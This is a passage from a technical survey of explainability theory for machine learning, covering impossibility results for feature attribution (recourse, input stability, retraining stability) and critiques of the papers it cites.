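The attribution can also change while the models' behaviour near 50,000 stays the same. If all three models gave 0.7 at both 30,000 and 70,000, the attribution would be −0.2 in every row. The natural rule takes a positive attribution to mean that more income helps. It wrongly implies that more income helps under the falling model in the table, and that it doesn't help under the rising model once the scores at 30,000 and 70,000 have changed. In the worst case, then, the rule has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity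 of 0, which is worse than a coin toss. Knowing that the outputs are probabilities wouldn't help, because all these scores already lie between 0 and 1.

### From one feature to many

For models with several features, Bilodeau and colleagues need their second axiom. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature parts, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the attribution that its own part would get if it were the whole model. This follows from the completeness, dummy and linearity axioms of the previous section. (The conditional version of SHAP violates it when features are correlated.)

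For sums of this kind, completeness and linearity together leave only one possible attribution:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

This is the one-feature formula applied to each feature, so all complete and linear methods agree on these models and miss the same information.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the neighbourhood the user asks about doesn't cover all the baseline values. In the table, the question was about incomes between 45,000 and 55,000, and the baseline incomes lay outside that range. The second is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight segments like the three models in the table. A neural network with a handful of hidden units can compute any of those three.

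The proof then takes a few lines. Pick one model for which the answer to the user's question is yes and one for which it is no, both sums of piecewise linear parts. Outside the neighbourhood, bend each part of the second model up or down until every feature has the same attribution as in the first. The answers to the question don't change, because the neighbourhood is untouched. The user now sees identical attributions for the two models, so the rule must answer yes with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p, which gives

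specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing traces that same line. Adding more complicated models to the class can't help the user, because both numbers are minimums over the class and a larger class can't raise them.

### A common misreading

This theorem rules out a guarantee about local behaviour for methods that satisfy both axioms. Unlike most impossibility theorems in the field, it doesn't show that its axioms conflict, although Caraker and colleagues read it that way. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* correctly cites the paper for the Shapley value's failure to distinguish the local behaviour of different functions.

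Dropping completeness does not by itself solve the problem. For example, a method that gives every feature the attribution 1/3 is not complete, but it is still useless for recourse. The theorem does not establish whether methods outside its class do any better, so each one has to be evaluated separately.

### Ways around the theorem

A user can avoid the impossibility result by choosing a different baseline. Suppose the baseline is the same applicant with only the income changed, to 55,000. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients then both give income the attribution f(x) − f(x′) and every other feature zero. Under the rising model this is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the raise would add 0.1 to the score. The first assumption fails because the baseline is now inside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. But the user could get the same number by running the model on both inputs and subtracting.

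Knowing more about the model also helps with this problem. If the bank guarantees that the score either never falls or never rises as income goes up, an attribution of 0.2 against a single baseline of 30,000 shows that the score never falls. A raise then can't lower the score, although it might not change it. The guarantee rules out models like the falling one in the table, whose scores rise as income increases from 30,000 and then fall.

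The plain gradient is a third option. It equals 0.02, −0.02 and 0 per thousand of income for the three models in the table, so it separates them perfectly. It can do so because it isn't complete: its value has nothing to do with the distance from any baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient succeeds at recourse when the user asks about a small enough neighbourhood. How small depends on the model, however, and a model may turn sharply just beyond x. For one radius to work across a whole class of models, the class needs a limit on curvature. If the slope can change by at most β per unit, a feature with positive slope g satisfies

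f(x + ε) ≥ f(x) + gε − βε²/2,

so an increase is sure to help as long as ε is less than 2g/β. With a slope of 0.02 per thousand and β = 0.01, the promise extends to raises of under 4,000.

### Does any explanation of a single input escape?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, first posted in December 2022, concerns whether an explanation helps answer a particular question about the model. More recent work asks whether an explanation gives the user any information at all. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues consider a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class. Seeing the prediction at x rules out some models in the class, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of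 outputs that the prediction alone allowed.

By this definition, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, even if the user knows that the gradient is never large. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change, which is the curvature condition above.

SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The proof uses the fact that SHAP values at x depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. With continuous features, a random sample will almost surely contain no such points. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled point in its own small box and assign it any output without changing the SHAP values at x. Limiting the depth to K prevents this because the tree then has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, too few to assign arbitrary values to every point in a large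 enough sample.

SHAP also fails for sums of one-feature trees, even though it recovers each feature's own contribution exactly on these models. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same models in their proof. Each contribution is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ, and if fⱼ can jump freely, a user can infer little from that value about fⱼ at other points.

Günther and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods are not at fault, since no local explanation can determine an arbitrarily complicated function. They recommend also giving users other information, such as how complex or stable the model is. This seems right, but being informative is a very weak requirement. An explanation meets it by ruling out anything, even in a tiny region around x, and they leave open how much a user needs to learn from an explanation to act on it.

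### Worst case and ordinary case

Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all the models in a class, so a single unusual model can make them low. Most lenders don't use models that reward incomes of 55,000 and penalise incomes of 70,000. Someone who knew how likely each kind of model was could learn something from an attribution, even though it guarantees nothing. Neither the theorem nor the definition that Günther and colleagues use covers that kind of inference. The definition counts only models that the user can exclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues name high-probability conclusions as a topic for future work.

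Some evidence suggests that the failures also occur outside contrived models. For simple polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their proof needs the baseline to have mean zero, an assumption they don't mention. For example, if the function is x² and both the inputs and the baseline are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the attribution is x² − 1/3 and the slope is 2x. These have opposite signs when x is between 0 and 0.58 or below −0.58, which covers half of all inputs.

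Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks, retraining ten networks for each dataset and testing the methods on 20 examples. On recourse and spurious features, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. Querying the model directly, by changing a feature and checking the new output, could outperform the more complex methods. The correct answers in the experiments came from 20 direct queries per feature, which somewhat favors direct querying, so the attributions' poor results are more informative than this comparison.

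*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on language models, applying it to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts. The experiment switched features off in 100 sentences and compared the effects with SHAP values computed for each sentence and with SHAP values averaged over many. The per-sentence values better predicted both the size and the direction of the effects. When the comparison included only features active in the sentence, the advantage on direction remained but the advantage on size disappeared, so the latter had come from knowing which features were active. SHAP can therefore carry information about the direction of an effect in a real network, even though no theorem guarantees it.

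### The price of asking the model directly

If attributions guarantee so little, a user with access to the model may learn more by querying it. The number of queries needed depends on the question. Checking whether a raise of exactly 5,000 helps takes two queries. Checking whether a feature has an effect *anywhere* in a region takes many more, because the effect may be confined to a small part of it. If the effect occurs in 1% of the region, about 300 random queries will find it with 95% probability.

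With many features, the affected part can be far smaller. Bilodeau and colleagues bound the number of queries needed and give an example in which 20,000 are enough, but the example doesn't account for effects at a corner of the region. If a model can't change too abruptly, an effect at one point spreads to a small ball around it, and random queries only need to hit the ball. In ten dimensions, however, only 1/1,024 of a ball centred on a corner lies inside the region, so the search could take up to 1,024 times as many queries, or about 20 million. That many queries may be practical for a small loan model but hardly for a large one behind a paid interface, and an applicant who receives a letter from the bank can't query the model at all.

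### Combining many attributions

Günther and colleagues prove that, in their setting and for the same rich classes of models, any finite number of SHAP or gradient explanations is as uninformative as a single one.

Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove a feature that matters to the output. They construct a model of two features with data that lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. SHAP with a random baseline mixes feature values from different data points, and most of the mixtures fall outside the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs there to cancel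 the first feature's effect in the SHAP calculation.

Shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values fixes this, because the averages then also cover the mixtures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every such mixture has no effect on any of them, and that a small average means that removing the feature does little harm. The second result holds even for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, however inaccurate the approximation is. These results don't contradict the theorems above. The first result requires SHAP values at every mixture, while those theorems concern a single input or a finite number of inputs. However, a feature that matters only for impossible people, such as those with high incomes and short account histories in the earlier example, will look important and stay in the model.

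### Local slopes against totals

Some years before these results, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a conflict between completeness and a simple demand about local behaviour. They were studying saliency maps, which are attributions for images that people usually view as heat maps. Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the input space splits into regions and in each region

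f(x) = w · x + b

for some weights w and a constant b. Srinivas and Fleuret call a map *weakly dependent* on the input if it stays the same throughout a region and depends only on that region's w and b. The gradient has this property, since it equals w everywhere in the region.

No such map can satisfy completeness as a sum. If the map is constant in a region, its sum is constant there too, but f(x) − f(x′) changes as x moves within the region (unless w is zero).

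Srinivas and Fleuret prove something stronger, because by "completeness" they mean only that some fixed formula can recover the output from the map and the input together. This looks much easier, and for a linear model without a constant the weights are enough, since w · x is the output. With D features, however, a region has D weights and one constant, while the map has only D numbers. Two different models must then share a map. The formula would give them the same output at every point of the region, but two linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which is a contradiction. Adding a baseline and its map doesn't help in general. (The counting step needs the map to vary continuously with w and b, because a discontinuous code can pack D + 1 numbers into D.)

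They show what this means for integrated gradients with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1,

which is zero everywhere else. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs are in the same region, where raising x₁ adds three times as much to the output as raising x₂ by the same amount. But at (1.5, 1.5) integrated gradients ranks x₂ first, because most of the path from the baseline runs through the other region. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Although the attributions give a fair account of where the total of 6 came from, they are a poor guide to what to change next.

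Their way out is to return more numbers. A ReLU network has a bias, a constant added to the input of each unit, and for any such network

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b,

where b now stands for the list of all the biases. To see why, treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases, so doubling all its inputs doubles its output, and any function with this scaling property equals its gradient times its input. The first term gives the features' shares and the second gives the biases' shares. The gradients with respect to the inputs and the bias terms stay constant within a region, and together with x they recover the output exactly.

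For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map shows nothing even though the output is 1. The full version assigns the 1 to the outer bias and zero to the input, which correctly indicates that small changes to x have no effect.

Including the bias terms makes an attribution longer and harder to read, because a large network has many of them. A loan applicant also can't change them. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret add up the bias terms layer by layer into a single heat map called FullGrad. In their tests on ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad rated least important changed the output less than doing the same with rival methods' ratings. But FullGrad is still a map with one number per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it, as they acknowledge. The best way of combining the terms also varied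 with the task. Taking absolute values worked well for finding important regions in photographs, but keeping the signs worked much better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

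## Can an explanation stay stable when the input changes slightly?

Two applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars would expect the same explanation for the same refusal. Most data also contain small errors, and few people would trust an explanation that changed with them. Researchers therefore ask for one of two kinds of input stability. *Lipschitz stability*, the bound given earlier, requires that the explanation change by at most L times as much as the input. *Continuity* requires only that φ(f, z) approach φ(f, x) as z approaches x.

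*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Lipschitz stability is strictly stronger than continuity. For example, the attribution √|x| is continuous, but moving x from 0 to 0.01 changes it by 0.1, and moving x from 0 to 0.0001 changes it by 0.01. The ratio of the change in attribution to the change in x grows without limit as the change in x shrinks, so no Lipschitz constant L is large enough.

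A continuous model can have a discontinuous attribution. When f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the smaller feature, as the example about demand monotonicity showed. Raising x₁ from 0.99 to 1.01 while x₂ stays at 1 moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂, although the output rises by only 0.01. Baseline Shapley splits the output equally between the two features, so its attributions barely change.

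Some methods guarantee stability. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) studies methods that work by removing features, and assumes that the model's output changes by at most L per unit change in the input. Under this assumption, each payoff v(S) in Baseline Shapley also changes by at most L per unit. Each attribution is an average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), so it changes by at most 2L per unit.

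SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is Lipschitz too. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives its constant as M/(2σ), where M is the largest gradient and σ is the amount of noise. This is slightly too small, though more noise still makes the explanation more stable. For f(x) = |x| with its corner rounded off, M is 1, so the paper's constant is 0.5/σ, but SmoothGrad's slope at zero can be close to 0.8/σ.

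A constant explainer is perfectly stable. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. They score reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small disturbances. The constant explainer scored 1, but the features it ranked highest had no predictive value (an R² of about zero). Multiplying each feature by its gradient picked out features with an R² of 0.87, yet its reliability over time was only 0.21. Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary for a useful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the gradient method's low reliability and high R². An impossibility theorem about stability needs a second requirement that the constant explainer fails.

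### Advice that always helps

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, chose usefulness as the second demand. Suppose a person at x can move by at most a distance δ. If some point within reach would give them the outcome they want, the attribution has to point towards such a point:

φ(f, x) = α(y − x) for some reachable y with the wanted outcome and some α > 0.

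Fokkema and colleagues call this *recourse sensitivity*. The condition is lenient because the attribution can have any length and point in any direction that works. If no change within reach would help, the attribution can be anything.

Even this is sometimes too much. Suppose a bank has one loan scheme for small firms, another for large firms and none for those in between. Let x measure a firm's size, scaled so that the bank lends when x is below −1 or above 1, and suppose a firm can change x by 1.2.

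A firm at −0.5 can get a loan by shrinking to −1.7, but it can grow only to 0.7, which isn't enough, so its attribution must be negative. By the same reasoning, the attribution for a firm at 0.5 must be positive. A continuous attribution that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must be zero somewhere in between. But every firm in between can get a loan by changing size, since those below 0.2 can shrink enough and those above −0.2 can grow enough. The attribution therefore fails for any firm where it is zero, because zero doesn't indicate whether to shrink or grow.

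The conflict depends on how far firms can move:

| Reach | Refused firms that can shrink enough | Refused firms that can grow enough | A continuous attribution that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | below −0.2 | above 0.2 | φ = x |
| 1.2 | below 0.2 | above −0.2 | none |
| 2.5 | all | all | φ = −1 |

The conflict arises only when the reach is above 1 and at most 2. With a reach of 0.8, there are firms that no change can help, and the attribution can pass through zero among them. With a reach of 2.5, the bank can tell every firm to shrink.

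Fokkema and colleagues prove exactly when a continuous attribution can point people to useful changes in a model with one feature. Leaving aside people who already have what they want, such an attribution exists if and only if we can assign everyone who has a useful change a direction that works for them, either raising or lowering the feature, so that the two groups' feature values don't touch. They extend this result to several features when a person can change only one at a time.

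Their main theorem is more general. For any reach, and almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The inputs only need to include a line segment longer than the reach, along which people are free to move. The theorem covers every attribution method, whereas the one by Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear methods. The impossibility holds even for f(x) = x² if people want to raise the output by a fixed amount that is within reach from x = 0.

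### How much does the theorem cost?

Taken literally, the impossibility result may affect very few inputs. In the loan example with a reach of 1.2, the attribution φ = x is continuous and is good advice for every firm except one at exactly zero. The same is true of SmoothGrad for x², where it returns 2x.

However, this works only because the definition ignores the attribution's length. Firms at −0.01 and 0.01 get attributions that differ by only 0.02, yet one is told to shrink and the other to grow. If every useful attribution had to have at least some positive length m, the attribution would jump by at least 2m where its sign changes. So the advice has to reverse somewhere, and a continuous attribution only makes the reversal harder to see by approaching zero near that point.

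Existing methods can fail on a much larger scale. Fokkema and colleagues consider a person who wants to lower the output of f(x) = exp(−x²). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients returns f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. If people take the sign as the direction to move, everyone goes left, including those far to the right, who would have to cross the peak. Reversing the sign would misdirect the people on the left instead. Completeness causes this failure because, with one feature, it determines the attribution, whether or not the attribution is continuous.

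They also tested the methods on a model that checks profile pictures for a website. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods returned zero for every pixel, and SHAP returned the same tiny negative value for every pixel. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, returned either zero everywhere or a large positive value everywhere, depending on how it divided up the picture. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly would leave the contrast unchanged. Darkening only the background could have got the picture accepted, but none of the methods singled out the background.

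### Ways around the conflict

A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that has the wanted outcome. It is always recourse sensitive, and in the classification setting it can be discontinuous only where two or more points tie for nearest. Ties are impossible if the set of inputs with the wanted outcome is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as it does for linear models. *ElliCE* (2026), which looks for counterfactuals that remain valid across many equally good models, proves a Lipschitz bound for a convex set of this kind, under which the counterfactual moves no further than the input does. But Fokkema and colleagues consider it unworkable to use only such simple models, because adding a single squared feature can create ties.

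Another option is to keep the model and ignore the ties, which have measure zero in this setting. Fokkema and colleagues object that anyone close to a tie can find a nearly identical person who received very different advice, and in extreme cases everyone is close to a tie.

They find it more promising to change what the explanation returns, which could be a list of every direction that works. A firm between −0.2 and 0.2 would then see both "shrink" and "grow", and close neighbours would always share at least one option. The list still changes suddenly at −0.2 and 0.2, so it satisfies only a one-sided form of continuity, in which any option listed for a firm is also listed for its closest neighbours.

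An explanation can also give its advice in terms of a more abstract feature. "Move away from the middle" is the same advice for all refused firms, just as "increase the contrast" is for all rejected pictures. Such advice is stable because it leaves the choice of direction to the user, but a firm at −0.5 still needs to know that only shrinking will work.

If none of this is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability before recourse. That seems right for a firm that wants a loan, since a sudden change in advice does no harm if the old and new advice both work. A regulator comparing the letters sent to two nearly identical firms might disagree.

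### When the model itself jumps

Sengupta and colleagues combine stability with a form of fidelity. They propose four axioms, under which explanations should change little when there is slight noise in the input, when someone merges duplicate features, when the model receives a minor update, and when the data shift mildly. (The last follows from a Lipschitz bound on the explainer, because averages of slowly changing explanations also change slowly.) To exclude constant explainers, they add *local faithfulness*, which requires that for some c > 0 and all z near x,

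d(φ(f, x), φ(f, z)) ≥ c · |f(x) − f(z)|,

where d measures the distance between two explanations.

They then prove that no locally faithful explainer is stable at a point where the model's output jumps. If f jumps at x, some inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least a fixed amount η. The explanations for these inputs must then differ from the explanation at x by at least cη.

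This result follows almost directly from the definition of local faithfulness, which requires the explanation to change whenever the output does. The proof uses no other property of explanations. The definition is also an odd account of fidelity. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient w is exactly right everywhere, but it fails the definition because it stays the same while the output changes. Sengupta and colleagues use this explainer as their example of perfect stability.

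Completeness can replace local faithfulness in the theorem. When the baseline is fixed, the sum of a complete attribution changes by exactly as much as the output between inputs x and z, so the absolute changes in the individual attributions add up to at least |f(x) − f(z)|. SHAP and integrated gradients attributions must therefore jump wherever the model's output does. The inequality also applies to models that are steep but continuous. If ten more dollars of income raise a score by 0.6, the attributions must change by at least 0.6 in total.

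It isn't clear that an explanation should stay stable where the model's output jumps. If a bank's model has a cut-off at an income of 50,000, it treats applicants just above and just below that figure differently, and an accurate explanation would reflect the difference. Sengupta and colleagues accept this point, and suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability away from its jumps.

### Is the explainer unstable, or the model?

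A common measure of instability searches the neighbourhood of an input for the change δ that maximises

‖φ(f, x + δ) − φ(f, x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

If the same δ also changes the prediction, a large value may come from the model rather than the explanation method. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares explanations only when the model's top class stays the same. The tests used four networks, about 70,000 images from three datasets, and five kinds of change: rotation, sideways shifts, brightness, noise and JPEG compression.

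They tested integrated gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and Grad-CAM (which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network). Three scores compare the maps before and after each change: the similarity of their spatial patterns, the agreement between their rankings, and the overlap between their 100 highest values out of 150,528. The results for ImageNet photographs were:

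| Method | Spatial similarity | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The methods came in the same order on the other two datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale rank correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation, and the averages in the table fit their formula only if the rank column uses that scale. A score of 0.60 is then a correlation of about 0.2, which suggests that, contrary to their conclusion, integrated gradients does not mostly preserve the order of importance.

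Grad-CAM also leads partly because its maps are coarse. The benchmark doesn't realign the maps after rotating or shifting an image. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right and the highlighted region follows it, the explanation loses points even though it changed as it should. Grad-CAM's map starts as a grid of about 7 by 7 cells, so a small movement changes it less.

Some of the published numbers can't be right. The highest shares of images that kept their class under the five changes average 41%, yet the reported average for ImageNet is 63%. Grad-CAM's lowest score for any network on ImageNet is reported as 0.79, above its average of 0.72. The large gap between Grad-CAM and the rest may well remain after a correction, but the smaller differences deserve little weight.

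Requiring an altered input to keep the same top class is a weak filter, because the model's confidence may still have collapsed. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two images as similar only if the model's raw scores for the predicted class are also close. They show that ordinary noise tests are risky with an example in which barely visible noise made the model misclassify about half of the altered images, and slightly more noise raised that to 85%. They instead train a generator for each image to produce variants with similar scores. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) applies a similar rule to models that detect network attacks, and alters only continuous measurements such as traffic rates.

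A model can give the same output for two similar inputs but behave differently around each. When f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the inputs (0.99, 1) and (1, 0.99) both give 0.99, but only x₁ matters locally at the first and only x₂ at the second. The gradient correctly changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

If an explainer is rerun on the same model and input, any variation must come from its own random sampling. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran explainers 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets and measured how many of the top features kept clearly separate scores across the runs. With a random forest as the model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on every input in two of the datasets, and on 74% and 96% of inputs in the others. This test can't detect sensitivity to the input, since the input never changes. A low result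 can also mean that two features are about equally important, in which case no number of runs would put them in a reliable order.

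## Can feature rankings agree across equally good models?

Suppose a dataset records people's height in both centimetres and inches, and a linear model predicts shoe size from the two columns. Once rescaled to standard units, the columns are identical. If the best prediction is 2 times the rescaled height, the coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same predictions. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 4 for the first two pairs and 2 for the third, so it gives both columns equal weight. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 2 for all three pairs, so the result depends on the fitting algorithm, which typically puts all the weight on one column. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) uses lasso and ridge to show that models with identical predictions can assign different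 importance to the same features.

The previous section held the model fixed and changed the input. Here the model changes, and the demand is retraining stability.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. Write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f. They want a ranking to have three properties:

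- *Fidelity*: j ranks above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- *Retraining stability*: the ranking is the same for every model f.
- *Full ranking*: of any two features, one ranks above the other.

The obstacle is the Rashomon property, which holds for features j and k if some model f gives more importance to j and an equally good model f′ gives more to k. The name comes from "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models can fit the same data well.

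A full ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for f′. But f′ gives more importance to k, so fidelity requires k above j. So no ranking can have all three properties. In the height example, f has coefficients (2, 0) and f′ has (0, 2).

### How much the definitions decide

The impossibility comes mostly from defining stability as one ranking for all models. Caraker and colleagues also include the demand for a full ranking, but fidelity and stability already conflict without it, because fidelity to f requires j above k and fidelity to f′ requires k above j. Tying the two features doesn't resolve the conflict, since a tie doesn't put j above k as f requires.

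All three demands matter under a weaker version of fidelity, which only requires that the ranking never put j above k when k is more important in the model. Any two of the demands are then compatible. A single model's own ranking has fidelity, and it is full unless two features have the same score. A ranking that ties every pair of features the models rank differently has fidelity and is stable, and alphabetical order is stable and full.

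Alphabetical order is also a counterexample to a larger claim by Caraker and colleagues, that every method either follows a single model and is unstable or averages over models and reports ties. A fixed arbitrary order is stable and has no ties, so it belongs to neither family. It is useless as an explanation, but a theorem about every method has to cover it.

### When equally good models disagree

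The theorem matters only where the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it often does. If swapping two features, j and k, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then any model that relies more on j can be turned into an equally accurate model that relies more on k by feeding it the two features in swapped order. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, each order occurs half the time over fresh datasets and random seeds.

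The swap argument doesn't use correlation, although they list zero correlation as an escape from its conclusion. Two independent features with equal effects could also swap places in the ranking from one dataset to the next. Correlation matters because it allows large changes in the coefficients with little increase in error. In a linear model fitted to features in standard units, moving δ from one coefficient to the other raises the average squared error by 2(1 − ρ)δ², where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.98, the increase is a fiftieth of what it is at ρ = 0.

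The order of correlated features becomes unreliable only when they also have similar importance. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a reversal rate of 48%, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a rate of 2%. In data on 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed order, because age contributed about three times as much.

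Part of the instability in the cancer experiment came from using a different split of the data for each model. With different splits, 162 of the 435 feature pairs had a reversal rate above 10%, compared with 102 with one fixed split. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns during training, all 50 models were identical. Removing this randomness gives a bank a reproducible ranking, but that ranking could change with new data. The order of 45 pairs still varied among models trained without internal randomness on different 80% samples of the rows.

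Neural networks disagreed on 87% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement could have come from SHAP itself, since *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that rerunning SHAP on the same trained model and input can change even the top feature. But when Caraker and colleagues reran SHAP 20 times on one network, only 11% of pairs were unstable, so the networks' attributions really did differ. However, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

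To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a reversal rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 93% of those with at least 20 features. The survey counted reversals anywhere in the ranking, so it does not support the claim in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets.

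They also call 68% a lower bound, because 20 models are often too few to detect a pair whose true rate is near 10%. But 68% could also be too high. By their figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 100 such pairs would almost certainly count as unstable if the pairs behaved independently.

### How lopsided one model can be

A reversal matters more if each model relies much more on one of the features than the other. Boosted trees tend to do this because each tree is trained on the errors left by the trees before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how the feature that the first tree happens to use gains a lasting advantage. That tree removes part of the signal the two features share, and the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to use the same feature.

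*The Attribution Impossibility* puts a number on the advantage. Once the model has used feature j, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance of feature k is left that j doesn't account for. If later splits go to the two features in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ², and importance is proportional to the number of splits, then

φⱼ / φₖ = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.8 this amplification factor is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The measured ratios of split counts are much smaller at high correlations:

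| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

Caraker and colleagues correct the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. A tree with a single split only separates high values of the feature from low ones, which captures 2/π of the variance, or about 64%, if the feature is normally distributed. The value of α that best fits the data is 0.60. With that value, the corrected factor is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and approaches 2.5 as the correlation nears 1, instead of growing without limit.

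The correction works for trees with one split but not in general. For depth 6, the fitted value α = 0.60 predicts a ratio of 1.06 at ρ = 0.3, but the measured ratio is 1.65. Neither formula depends on the number of trees, but the experiments in the first-mover paper show that a single model concentrates importance more and more as it adds trees. In those experiments, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible attributions of all the methods tested.

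The ratio behaves differently in other kinds of model. Lasso can drop one of two correlated features, which makes the ratio infinite. Random forests train their trees independently, so no feature gains a lasting advantage, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. (Caraker and colleagues derive both results without testing them, and their derivation for forests is informal.) A forest is still equally likely to rank either of two symmetric features first, but the features' scores are nearly equal. The bounds on the ratio therefore distinguish forests from lasso, which the impossibility theorem does not.

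Caraker and colleagues also wrote their theory's 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but the amplification factor depends on the split proportions, which are among the 16 axioms. The check shows that the factor follows from the assumed proportions, but testing the proportions themselves requires measurements like those in the table.

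Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom required the features' early advantages to balance out in every collection of models, which is false for a collection of copies of the same model.

### Averaging over many models

The way out that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train M models independently, average their attributions, and report ties between features that the average can't separate. Suppose the true gap in average importance between two features is Δ, and the difference between their attributions varies across models with standard deviation σ. To keep the chance of ranking them the wrong way round below 5%, the ensemble needs about

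M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

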